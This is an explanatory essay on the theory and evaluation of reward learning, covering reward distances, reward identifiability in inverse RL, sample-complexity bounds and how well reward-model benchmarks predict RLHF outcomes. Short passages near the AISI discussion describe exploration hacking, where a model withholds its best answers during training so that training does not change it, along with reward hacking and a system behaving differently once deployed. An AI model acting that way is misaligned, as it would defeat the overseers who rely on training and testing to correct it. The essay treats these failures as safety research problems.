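Skalse and colleagues reply that the magnitudes do not matter for ranking rewards. This is reasonable for four rewards as different as these. It is less reassuring when choosing between two good candidates, because noise that shrinks all correlations by 40% also shrinks the difference between 0.99 and 0.95 from 0.04 to 0.024. And no regret bound can help if a perfect reward would get an estimated distance of 0.90. A tester would need a much more accurate estimate before using STARC as a guarantee in such an environment.

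### When nobody knows the true reward

All these calculations require the true reward, which is usually unknown outside benchmarks. In a benchmark, a tester can train policies on a few rewards, find the distance at which the policies start to fail, and use it as an empirical threshold in place of the missing constants. In PointMaze, policies did well on learned rewards with EPIC distances up to 0.1 and badly on those with distances of 0.4 or more. The threshold may not carry over to another task, and under random coverage the Mirage reward would have met it, with a distance of 0.017.

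Another option is the proxy reward that Gleave and colleagues suggest, which is within ε of the true reward. They use the triangle inequality to limit how far a learned reward can be from the true one, but the inequality also gives a lower limit, which is more useful in practice:

distance to the true reward ≥ distance to the proxy − ε.

If the proxy were the PointMaze regression reward, which is 0.036 from the true reward under random coverage, a learned reward identical to it could be certified only to within 0.036 of the true reward. At that distance, EPIC's published bound guarantees nothing, even in the two-state world. But the state-only AIRL reward is at least 0.536 from this proxy, so a tester would know from the triangle inequality that it is at least 0.50 from the true reward. A proxy is therefore better for rejecting rewards than for accepting them. STARC distances also obey the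 triangle inequality, and they suit this use better than EPIC distances because they are complete.

Errors in human labels make a small ε hard to confirm. Suppose annotators score transitions with random errors whose variance is 1% of the true reward's. Even the true reward would then have a correlation of 0.995 with the labels, a Pearson distance of 0.05. To measure distances below 0.011 directly, the tester would need errors with a variance below 0.05% of the reward's, or enough repeated labels to average the errors down to that level.

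The last option is to group learned rewards by their distances from one another and trust the larger groups more. This might have worked in PointMaze. By the triangle inequality, the regression and preference rewards are at most 0.105 apart under random coverage, while both AIRL rewards are at least 0.5 from either of them. A tester could have seen that the two good rewards were close without knowing the true reward. But the regret bound gives little assurance that findings from inspecting one of them apply to the other. At a distance of 0.105, the published bound allows a regret of 95 in the two-state world, where regret cannot exceed 10.

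The regression and preference rewards also had the advantage of learning from labels that a program derived from the true reward, so the labels contained no systematic error. If human annotators all preferred confident answers to correct ones, the rewards learned from their labels would agree closely and be wrong in the same way. Similarly, in the classification experiment of Nyanhongo and colleagues, rewards that were close together tended to come from the same agent, whether or not that agent behaved well. Agreement between rewards can't rule out an error in their common source. To rule one out, a tester needs to know how the data depend on the true reward, and needs a guarantee that the algorithm will recover the true reward, whatever it is.

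## Proving that a learning algorithm will find a good reward

A guarantee of that kind is a theorem about the algorithm, usually of this form: whatever the true reward is, after n samples the learned reward is within a distance ε of it with probability at least 1 − δ. Computer scientists call such an algorithm probably approximately correct (PAC). If the distance is sound with constant U, the normalised regret is at most Uε with the same probability.

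Such a theorem could replace a grid of experiments. The 600-run comparison of four algorithms tested one true reward per environment, on three datasets. A PAC theorem covers every true reward, and δ allows for bad luck in the data and in the fitting. The regret bound also covers every policy that training could reach without lowering the learned return, so there is no need to repeat policy training with different seeds. However, the bound does not guarantee that training will make progress.

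### From samples to regret

Each step of the argument needs its own assumptions.

| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Behaviour reveals how the true reward ranks policies | The demonstrator follows the assumed behavioural model, and rewards that rank policies differently produce different behaviour |
| n samples bring the learned reward within ε | The samples cover every choice that matters, and the algorithm finds the best fit |
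| A distance of ε limits regret to Uε | The policy runs with the transition probabilities and discount that define the distance, and someone knows U |
| The trained system respects the limit | Training does not lower the learned return, and the system behaves in use as it did in training |

As an example, suppose the true reward in the two-state world is R, which gives 1 for each arrival in y, and the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. In each state the better action is worth exactly 1 more than the other, so the demonstrator picks it 73% of the time. The algorithm counts the choices in each state and uses their log-odds to estimate the gap in value between the two actions. These two gaps are enough to rank all policies. With VAL distances U is 2.43, so guaranteeing a normalised regret below 0.1 requires a distance below 0.041. By the usual formula for the error of estimated log-odds,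 the algorithm gets that close with 95% probability after about 1,450 observed choices in each state.

If every reward were a tenth as large and β stayed at 1, the demonstrator would pick the better action only 52.5% of the time, and the same accuracy would require about 115,000 choices per state. This number grows without limit as the reward shrinks towards zero, so no fixed n works for every true reward. A theorem about this demonstrator therefore has to exclude very small rewards.

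### Rewards that the data cannot tell apart

The calculation worked because the demonstrator made mistakes. A perfect demonstrator reveals less about the reward, however many demonstrations there are. The true reward is only partially identifiable when several rewards would produce the same data but differ in ways that matter.

If we subtract 1 from R each time the agent chooses "go", the best policy is still to get to y and stay there.

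| | R | R with a cost per "go" |
|---|---|---|
| Value of "get to y and remain" | 10 | 9.5 |
| Value of "always stay" | 5 | 5 |
| Value of "always go" | 5 | −5 |
| Value of "get to x and remain" | 0 | −0.5 |
| Optimal demonstrator: "go" from x, "stay" in y | Always | Always |
| Boltzmann demonstrator (β = 1): "go" from x | 73% | 71% |
| Boltzmann demonstrator (β = 1): "stay" in y | 73% | 95% |

"Always stay" and "always go" have the same return under R, but "always stay" scores 10 points higher under the version with the cost. An optimal demonstrator behaves identically under both rewards, so an algorithm that learns from optimal demonstrations could return either. If R is the true reward and the algorithm returns the other, the VAL distance stays at 0.38 however many demonstrations the algorithm sees. Training on the learned reward could then move the policy from "always go" to "get to x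 and remain", which raises the return under the learned reward from −5 to −0.5 but lowers the true return from 5 to 0, a loss of half its range. If training starts from some randomising policies, the true return can fall by as much as 6.6 out of 10.

Skalse and Abate prove that optimal demonstrations can fail to determine how the reward ranks policies in every environment except one with a single state and two actions. They expect rewards that fit the same demonstrations to be far apart in most environments, but do not calculate the distance. In the two-state world, two rewards that share this best policy can be up to 0.83 apart, on a scale where opposite rewards are 1 apart.

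If optimal demonstrations include every optimal action in every state, they determine which policies are best. A policy that fully optimises the learned reward in the same environment then has zero regret. This guarantee can fail if the demonstrator habitually chooses one of several equally good actions, because the algorithm cannot distinguish an unused optimal action from a worse one.

Boltzmann-rational demonstrations are far more informative. How often the demonstrator makes each mistake shows how much return that mistake loses, so the penalty for leaving y can be inferred from the demonstrator in the table. Skalse and Abate prove that, with unlimited data, this model determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, so the STARC distance goes to zero. The same is true of maximal causal entropy (MCE), in which the demonstrator maximises return plus a bonus, weighted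 by α, for keeping its choices random.

### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

People are not Boltzmann-rational, so the first assumption in the table of steps is false in practice. Skalse and Abate consider an algorithm that assumes one behavioural model when the demonstrator follows another, and ask which mismatches still lead to a reward equivalent to the true one in the limit of infinite data.

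| Assumed model | Mismatches that preserve the order of all policies | Mismatches that preserve the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | A wrong β | Any demonstrator who sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often |
| MCE | A wrong α | No simple description |

A wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the reward. In the two-state world, an algorithm that assumes β = 2 when the true value is 1 halves both gaps and returns R/2.

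The more generous entry for Boltzmann rationality has a drawback. Suppose a demonstrator picks the best action 90% of the time in every state, however bad the mistake would be. Because the odds are the same in every state, the algorithm infers that the gap in value between actions is also the same, and it returns a multiple of R. If the true reward includes the cost per "go", the learned reward has the right best policy but is again at a distance of 0.38 from the true reward.

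Errors in the discount or the transition probabilities are much more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that, for all three models, an algorithm that assumes a slightly wrong value of either is not guaranteed to find a reward at a STARC distance of less than 0.5 from the true one. (The discount result excludes environments where actions have no effect.) With the wrong value, two rewards at the maximum distance of 1 can produce the same behaviour. The algorithm returns one reward for that behaviour, and by the triangle inequality, that reward cannot be closer than 0.5 to both.

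A discount error of 0.01 can reverse a reward. Suppose the true reward is R, the Boltzmann demonstrator uses a discount of 0.9, and the algorithm assumes 0.89. R fits the data perfectly, because the gaps between actions are 1 at either discount. R plus potential shaping for a discount of 0.89, with a potential of 200 at y, fits equally well. But at 0.9 the shaping no longer cancels and leaves a penalty of 0.01 × 200 = 2 for each arrival in y, which turns R into −R. A policy trained on this reward with the correct discount goes to x and stays there, giving a normalised regret of 1.

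Training the policy with a discount of 0.89 as well fixes that failure. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes the best actions most often, so any reward that reproduces its choices at the assumed discount also makes the same actions optimal at that discount. This fix doesn't work for wrong transition probabilities, because the policy has to run in the real environment. If the algorithm wrongly assumes that "stay" never slips, it can assign any reward to the transition in which it does.

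An algorithm biased towards small numbers would also have chosen R over a reward with entries as large as 200. The same objection applies to the worst-case results on held-out error. Skalse and Abate reply that most of their analysis still holds when they add assumptions about the algorithm's biases or the true reward. They also cite experiments in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors in the learned reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. Those experiments are more encouraging than the theorem, which allows a large error for an arbitrarily small mismatch.

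However, the mismatch in discounting is unlikely to be small. Behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, so the weight they give a reward falls quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows, while all three standard models assume exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate point out that even in reinforcement learning, researchers choose the discount somewhat arbitrarily.

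They show that for every continuous behavioural model, some pairs of very different rewards produce almost the same behaviour, so a tiny error in the estimated policy can lead to the wrong reward. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the proof uses only rewards close to zero. These are the same rewards that would take unlimited data to learn in the two-state world, and it is reasonable to exclude them.

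Learning the behavioural model along with the reward doesn't avoid all these problems. Skalse and Abate cite a result showing that the two can't be learned together from a single stream of data. An algorithm that looks for the simplest combination of model and reward always has degenerate solutions available, which explain the behaviour without capturing what the person wants.

### Experiments that a negative theorem makes unnecessary

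These impossibility results can still save training runs. Suppose one of the four algorithms in the 600-run comparison assumes optimal demonstrators, and the team needs a reward that stays safe if training stops early. The ambiguity theorem rules that algorithm out in any realistic environment, however much data it has. Dropping it saves 150 runs, and the team doesn't need to test whether more demonstrations would help.

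A negative theorem also applies to algorithms that do not exist yet, so a new variant does not need new experiments to reveal the same limitation. If an object leaves the reward ambiguous, anything computed from that object leaves the reward at least as ambiguous. Skalse and Abate use this to show that no behavioural model based on the optimal values of actions (the Q in the Boltzmann formula) guarantees even the right optimal policies when the assumed transition probabilities are wrong.

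The theorem rules out a guarantee, but the method may still do well on most tasks. A team that cares about typical performance still has to test, though it can choose its tests better. For an algorithm based on Boltzmann rationality, it makes sense to vary the demonstrator's discount and the environment's dynamics, but spending many runs on different values of β wastes them.

### How much data demonstrations require

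Skalse and Abate mostly consider unlimited data, so their theorems don't bound the number of samples, n. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound n for optimal experts. Because many rewards can explain the same behaviour, they estimate the feasible set, which contains every reward that makes the expert's behaviour optimal, and leave the choice among these rewards for later.

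In this setting, a task lasts H steps without discounting, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and both rewards and transition probabilities may change from step to step. The learner can place the system in any state at any step, try any action, and observe the next state and the expert's choice. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, every reward in the true set is within ε of some reward in the estimated set, and vice versa. Two rewards are within ε of each other if no entry differs by more than ε.

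With S states and A actions, some environments require an average of at least

(H³SA / 1024ε²) × (½ ln(1/δ) + S/5)

samples from any algorithm that meets this standard, even if the expert's policy is already known. The samples are then needed only to learn the transition probabilities. Doubling the length of the task multiplies the bound by eight, and halving ε multiplies it by four. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, H² replaces H³ and 512 replaces 1024.

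Metelli and colleagues also prove that a simple algorithm, which samples every combination of state, action and step equally often, needs no more samples than the lower bound, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Those factors can be large. In the smallest environment that the lower bound covers, with 9 states, 2 actions and 12 steps, the lower bound is about 10,700 samples and the upper bound is nearly 3 billion when ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/32.

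For an environment with 400 states (as in a 20 by 20 grid), four actions and 100 steps, the lower bound is about 13 billion samples, or 260 million if the transition probabilities do not change over time. A PPO run in PointMaze took one million steps, so even the smaller bound equals the steps in 260 such runs. These bounds are for the hardest environments of this size. Others may need far fewer samples, but Metelli and colleagues leave open how to calculate the number for a particular environment.

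Their coverage condition is also hard to meet outside a simulator. A human expert cannot demonstrate what to do from every state at every moment, and an agent that learns from ordinary trajectories may almost never reach some states. Metelli and colleagues say that a guarantee on the largest error in any entry is then infeasible, and that the theory needs a weaker distance.

A larger problem is that this theorem does not bound regret. It guarantees that the estimated set of rewards is close to the true set, but a policy needs one reward to train on. The reward that is zero everywhere always belongs to both sets, because it makes all behaviour optimal. An algorithm could return this reward and still satisfy the theorem, and a policy trained on it could do anything. Metelli and colleagues list the choice of a single reward as an open question.

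Narrowing the set of possible rewards with a natural restriction can make the estimated set less accurate. Suppose the reward may depend only on the state, and the expert picks an action because it is slightly more likely than the alternative to reach a good state. If sampling error makes that action look slightly less likely to reach it, the expert's choice fits only rewards that are no higher in the good state than in the bad one. The estimated set is then at least 1 away from the true one, on a reward scale from −1 to 1, however small the sampling error was. Requiring the reward to be the same at every step causes a similar jump in error.

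### How much data comparisons require

For preference comparisons, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) bounds the loss of the final policy directly, which avoids the question of which reward is closest. It assumes that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

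They show why an ordinary best fit can fail even with plenty of data. In one example with four actions, nearly all the comparisons are between the first and second, and these reveal the weight of one feature. The weight of another feature depends on a single comparison between the second and third actions. About a quarter of the time, the annotator's answer is misleading and the fit gives that feature a positive weight when it should be negative. The policy may then choose the first or second action when the fourth is best. The expected loss stays above 0.1, and more comparisons of the first two actions do not reduce it.

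A pessimistic version of the same method avoids this problem. It considers all the weights that fit the comparisons reasonably well and picks the policy whose lowest value under any of them is highest. The first two actions look bad by this standard because their value depends on the poorly measured weight. The common comparisons are enough to judge the fourth action, so the loss shrinks to zero as more of these comparisons are collected.

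The coverage condition is therefore milder than the one for IRL. The comparisons have to be informative about the best policy, but they can leave bad alternatives uncertain, since a pessimistic method avoids them. A tester still cannot check the condition without some idea of what the best policy does. The guarantee also covers a reward learner and a training method together, so it does not apply to a reward model that is fitted in the ordinary way and then optimised with PPO. The χ² penalty of Huang and colleagues is closer to the pessimistic approach, because it keeps the policy away from responses that the reference policy rarely gives.

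Neither theorem gives a usable sample size for large neural reward models. In 2025, Skalse still listed finite-data bounds among the field's open problems. He notes that upper bounds usually far exceed the amount of data an algorithm needs in practice, but he values them for comparing methods. If one method's bound grows polynomially with problem size and another's grows exponentially, the first method will probably need less data.

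### Can theory give assurance that tests cannot?

Skalse argues that purely empirical methods cannot give satisfactory assurance about very powerful AI systems. He wants quantitative guarantees that follow from explicit assumptions, so that others can audit them. A mature science of interpretability, which studies the internal workings of trained networks, might also provide such guarantees, but he thinks it is advancing too slowly. He therefore proposes a theory of reward learning that would establish which methods find a good reward, under what conditions, and what happens when those conditions don't hold.

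He expects rewards to matter even though language models learn mostly by imitation. A chess program can become slightly better than strong players by imitating them, but to invent new strategies it has to optimise something. He is particularly interested in IRL because ordinary behaviour is far more plentiful than the labels that RLHF needs.

Skalse thinks that with more researchers, a mathematical theory of outer alignment (the problem of specifying the right objective) could take one to three years. He bases this estimate on how quickly he has obtained results so far. The estimate seems optimistic because most of those results concern a single agent in a fully observable environment with unlimited data. When a reader asked how close the agenda could come to solving outer alignment, he replied that it would show either how reward learning can solve the problem or precisely why it can't.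 Given the results on misspecification, the second outcome looks at least as likely as the first.

By his own account, the agenda does nothing for inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system pursues the objective it was trained on, and this may be the larger problem. It affects the last step of the argument from samples to regret, because a regret bound applies only to a policy whose learned return someone has measured. If a system behaves differently once it is in use, it is not following the policy that was measured, so the bound does not apply.

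Another objection is that the guarantees still require experiments. Only studies of people can establish how choices depend on preferences, so some of the testing moves from policies to demonstrators. That could be worthwhile, since one sound study of human choice would apply to many algorithms, while a policy test evaluates only one reward. But no such study will produce a model without errors, and Skalse and Abate have shown that some guarantees fail even when the errors are small. They recommend using IRL cautiously, combining it with other data and evaluating the learned rewards carefully, which brings back the tests that a guarantee was meant to replace.

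One of Skalse's proposals would use an imperfect guarantee. Suppose a theorem ensures that, when policies are pictured as points in a polytope, the arrows of the learned and true rewards are at most 5 degrees apart. Then moving the policy in any direction within 85 degrees of the learned arrow cannot lower the true return. Training can safely follow such directions and stop when none is left. This gives up some possible improvement but does not require the constant U.

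In *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) invites both theoretical and experimental research, but most of the specific projects it suggests are experimental, such as deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether alignment methods can correct them. AISI also wants ways to detect exploration hacking, in which a model withholds its best answers during training so that training does not change it. Exploration hacking could defeat a guarantee even if every policy that maximises the reward is safe, because training would never reach one of those policies.

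AISI asks for theory about two sources of error in reward models: the limits of human judgement and the model's failure to generalise. It suggests representing limited human judgement as a rater who sees only part of the output, or who has much less time to compute than the model being rated. A theory of this kind would describe how the labels for language models go wrong, which Skalse and Abate's analysis of IRL does not do.

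Developers find a flaw in a reward by training a policy on it, then fix the flaw and train again. Each round removes the reward hacks that someone noticed, so the remaining ones may be harder to catch. AISI also asks whether researchers can model this process mathematically, and suggests using statistical analysis of over-optimisation and deliberately flawed benchmarks to predict its outcome.

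## Predicting the outcome of RLHF before training a language model

If developers could predict the result of a round of RLHF, they could skip the rounds that would fail. The distances and sample bounds from the earlier sections help little here, because nobody can sample all of a language model's possible responses or look up their true rewards. Researchers instead compute a metric on a few thousand responses, then train models to check how well the metric predicts the outcome of RLHF.

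### Equivalent rewards with one response per prompt

RLHF usually assigns one reward to each complete response, so the Markov decision process has a single step. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and every response leads to the same terminal state. Potential shaping therefore adds the same number to the reward of every response to a given prompt, but this number can differ between prompts. S′-redistribution changes nothing, because each action has only one possible next state. By the theorem on equal orderings, two reward models rank all policies the same way exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant for each prompt.

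Preference data do not determine these constants. In the Bradley–Terry model, adding a constant to both rewards multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* points out that the standard training loss constrains only differences between rewards. The constants do not affect policy training either. RLOO compares each response with others to the same prompt, so the constant cancels, and in the formula for the KL-penalised optimum it is absorbed into the normaliser Z.

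Differences in average reward between prompts can make a comparison of reward models misleading. Suppose the true rewards of two responses are 0 and 1 for one prompt, and 10 and 11 for another. A learned reward gives 1 and 0 for the first prompt, and 11 and 10 for the second, so it prefers the wrong response both times. Over all four responses, the two rewards still have a correlation of 0.98 and a Pearson distance of only 0.10. Subtracting each prompt's average reward first fixes this, and the correlation becomes −1. VAL, the canonicalisation used for STARC distances, reduces to this subtraction when there is only one step.

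EPIC and STARC treat a reward and ten times that reward as identical, and without a KL penalty the two have the same optimal policy. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy depends on the reward divided by β, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β. Suppose a reference policy gives two answers equal probability and the learned reward scores one 0.1 higher. Training to the optimum at β = 0.1 raises that answer's probability to 73%. Doubling the reward raises it to 88%, and multiplying the reward by ten raises it to 99.995%. If the higher score was a mistake, a larger scale does more damage. A distance for RLHF should therefore preserve the scale of rewards, or compare each reward after dividing it by the β that the team plans to use.

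The effect of reward scale also depends on the training algorithm. Wang and colleagues note that under RLOO, a wider spread of rewards within a prompt acts like a higher learning rate. GRPO, a similar algorithm, removes the scale of the rewards by dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of its group of responses. The table shows which changes to a reward model matter for each use.

| Change to the reward | Best-of-N choice | KL-penalised optimum | RLOO updates | GRPO updates, penalty aside |
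|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant per prompt | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Double every reward | Same | Farther from the reference policy | Larger | Same |
| Squeeze some gaps, keep the order | Same | Different | Different | Different |

Best-of-N sampling depends only on how the reward model orders the responses to each prompt. So does accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the better response gets the higher score. Accuracy should therefore predict best-of-N results better than it predicts RLHF results.

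### How well accuracy predicts training

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then optimised one policy for each reward model, starting every policy from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They treated each reward model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as learned rewards, so ten policies gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they calculated what share of the possible gain in true reward was achieved by the policy trained on the learned reward.

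This share had a rank correlation with accuracy of 0.75 under best-of-N sampling and 0.61 under PPO, where reward models of similar accuracy led to quite different results. The most informative test pairs compared a middling response with a poor one for best-of-N, and a top response with a middling one for PPO. This may be because the PPO runs had no KL penalty, so the policies could move far from the responses in the test data. Taking the test responses from the policy itself did not reliably help. Random label flips differ from the errors of real annotators, who tend to make the same mistakes, so the correlations may not carry over to reward models in use.

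Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human judges to score the trained policies. They had nine well-regarded reward models each score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For every prompt, they labelled the highest-scoring response as preferred and a response of random rank as rejected. They then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from such pairs without reinforcement learning. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies.

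The best of the nine trained models scored 1216, compared with 1178 for the model before training. Four scored slightly below 1178, including the one trained with the largest reward model (340 billion parameters). Frick and colleagues compared these scores with a dozen candidate measures from their own benchmark. The reward model's accuracy on 16,038 human preference pairs was the best predictor, and the benchmark reached a correlation of 0.77 with the votes. Scoring each reward model on its weaker categories instead of its average raised the correlation to 0.80, perhaps because training exploits any weakness. Scores on RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the votes.

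Nine reward models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.95 around the correlation of 0.77, without correcting for the researchers having picked the best of many measures. The experiment also favours accuracy, because DPO received only the order of the responses, not the size of the gaps between their scores. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may need different properties in a reward model.

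*RewardBench 2* tests whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts the results of training with PPO. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of the usual 50%. Across the 113 reward models that Malik and colleagues tested, the average benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with best-of-N performance on seven other tasks. For PPO, the score gave only a rough indication of which reward models were poor. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark trained policies of about the same quality, close to that of a comparable model trained with DPO. The DPO model averaged 60.3 on nine tasks, and the policy from which PPO started averaged 54.1.

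That pattern held only when the reward model and the policy shared a lineage. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT. Some reward models started instead from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which comes from the same pretrained network but was trained further in a different way. Several of these had top scores on the benchmark but often failed to improve the policy at all. Reward models trained on different prompts from those used in PPO also did worse. Malik and colleagues found the same gap between best-of-N and PPO with other benchmarks. They advise teams to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of using the finished reward model.

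| Experiment | Reward models | Optimisation | Correlation of benchmark with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 pairs | Best-of-N | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 pairs | PPO without KL penalty | 0.64 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-N | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Informative only for poor reward models |

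The table gives Pearson correlations, so the PPO figure for Wen and colleagues differs from the rank correlation above. A team that needs a reward model for best-of-N sampling can choose one from a good benchmark and probably skip further tests. For PPO, a benchmark can rule out the weakest candidates, but choosing among the rest still requires training runs. The survey of reasoning models reports a similar difference. Reward models that score every step of a solution are often better at selecting among finished solutions than those that score only the whole, but they can do worse in online reinforcement learning.

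### Accurate reward models that train slowly

This is partly because reinforcement learning uses the gaps between scores. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study how quickly the true reward rises when a policy trains on a learned reward.

Suppose a policy gives three responses, A, B and C, equal probability, and their true rewards are 1, 0 and −1. An accurate reward model scores them 0.01, 0 and −0.01. An inaccurate one scores them 1, −1 and 0, which puts B and C in the wrong order. In the simplest kind of policy, which stores one adjustable number (a logit) for each response, policy gradient training changes a response's logit at a rate equal to

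probability of the response × (its reward − the average reward).

For A, this is 0.0033 with the accurate model and 0.33 with the inaccurate one. Across all three responses, the average true reward at first rises 50 times as fast with the inaccurate model. Both models give A the highest reward, so training with either would eventually lead to the best policy, but a training run with a fixed budget may stop long before reaching it with the accurate model.

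The relevant quantity is the reward variance, meaning the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's own responses to a prompt. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3).

Reducing the variance a thousandfold therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer. This holds for any reward used to measure progress, including the true one, and for any language model that chooses each token with a softmax, the standard function for turning scores into probabilities. Low variance makes the gradient small, and the proof shows that it also keeps the gradient from growing quickly. The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, and the factor of proportionality depends on the network, so nobody can use the theorem to calculate how many steps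 a real run needs.

The bound is also loose. Dividing all scores by 10 divides their variance by 100, which raises the bound's minimum time by a factor of 4.6, but without a KL penalty, the actual slowdown under these assumptions is exactly tenfold.

A team could undo this uniform shrinkage by rescaling the reward. The problem is harder to fix when a reward model separates responses well in general but hardly distinguishes the ones this particular policy is likely to write. A second theorem covers such cases for policies with one logit per response. For any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model trains it arbitrarily slowly, while some reward model that gets nearly every comparison wrong trains it fast. The inaccurate model can do this by scoring one good response far above all the others. A third theorem proves that which of two reward models works better can depend on the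 starting policy. These two theorems prove that such reward models exist, but not that they are common.

To test whether variance matters in practice, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with RLOO. A large reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the true reward. Five learned rewards differed in how much of their training data came from the policy's own responses, and a sixth was the true reward with the gaps between its scores compressed. The researchers put all the rewards on the same scale before measuring the variance.

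| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

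The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. After one pass through the prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on the policy's own responses had a correlation of −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. In the first couple of passes, training on one learned reward worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, policies trained on learned rewards stopped improving sooner than those trained on the true reward, and some got worse.

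The paper acknowledges that the negative correlation for accuracy is partly an artefact of including a perfectly accurate reward that was designed to train slowly. A second experiment, with four public reward models, is a better guide to ordinary practice. The model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every starting policy. Training on it increased the reward it assigned the most, but the true reward did not rise to match. Which of the four worked best depended on the starting policy. A team could therefore use low variance as a reason to reject a reward model, but would need more than high variance to accept one. Measuring variance requires only a sample of the policy's responses and one reward score for each.

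Differences in variance might also contribute to the lineage effect in *RewardBench 2*, if a reward model from another lineage separates the policy's responses less well. Neither paper tests this.

### Errors that matter less than others

Accuracy also counts every wrong comparison equally. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) ask which errors slow the rise in true reward. They analyse policies whose logits are linear in fixed features of each response, again with exact gradients and a single prompt.

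One of their results qualifies the worst case for held-out error, in which perfect optimisation always finds a rare, overrated action. Shang and colleagues prove that if two rewards differ only on responses that are improbable enough at the start, training for a limited time leads to nearly the same policy under both. The total variation distance between the two policies (the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of responses) stays below ε for a training time T if the starting probability of the affected responses is at most

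2ε / (Δ exp(10B²T)),

where Δ is the largest error and B is the length of the longest feature vector. With Δ, B and T all equal to 1 and ε = 0.01, this is about one in a million. Doubling the training time reduces it to about four in a hundred billion. The theorem thus supports the intuition that a short run seldom finds a rare flaw, but its protection runs out quickly as training continues.

Some errors in the reward model can even help. Suppose a policy writes an excellent response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 50% of the time and a poor one otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The average reward is 0.26. If each response has its own logit, the excellent response's logit rises at a rate of 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.0074 and the mediocre one's at 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12, about 16 times as fast. The policy soon writes mostly mediocre responses, and Shang and colleagues prove that it can keep doing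 so for arbitrarily long. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response 0, that response's logit falls from the start and only the excellent one's rises. The true reward then improves more slowly at first, but the policy doesn't get stuck writing mediocre responses.

This analysis led to versions of accuracy that give less weight to harmless errors. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these usually predicted RLHF results better than ordinary accuracy did, but in some settings the correlation was still weak. The weights depend on the starting policy, so a single leaderboard cannot provide the right weights for every policy.

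### Forecasting a change in behaviour from a covariance

All of these measures rate a reward model as a whole. But developers often already have a policy and a reward model, and just want to know what will happen if they edit the reward model. In a preprint, Wang and colleagues predict this with a short calculation on responses from the current policy.

Take any feature of a response that a program can measure, such as its length. Let Δr be the new reward model's score for a response minus the old one's. The forecast is

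change in the feature's average ≈ κ × average over prompts of Cov(feature, Δr),

where the covariance runs over several responses to the same prompt, and κ is a positive number that sets the size of the effect.

Suppose four responses to a prompt have lengths of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens, and the edit changes their rewards by −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The average length is 250 and the average change is 0, so the covariance is

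[(−150)(−0.2) + (−50)(−0.1) + (50)(0.1) + (150)(0.2)] / 4 = 70/4 = 17.5.

The covariance is positive, so responses should get longer than they would have without the edit. Adding 5 to all four reward changes leaves the covariance at 17.5, while doubling them raises it to 35. The forecast therefore depends on the scale of the reward changes but not on a constant added to all of them for a given prompt, as a comparison for KL-penalised RLHF should.

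There are two ways to derive the formula. In the first, a small training step multiplies each response's probability by exp(η × advantage), where η is the step size, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. To first order in η, this changes the average of any feature by η times the feature's covariance with the reward. Training on the new reward instead of the old one therefore changes that average by an additional η times the feature's covariance with Δr. Early in training, κ is thus about η times the number of steps and does not depend on β. The second derivation starts from the KL-penalised optimum. Moving from the old optimum to the new one multiplies each probability by exp(Δr/β), which for a small edit gives the same formula with κ = 1/β.

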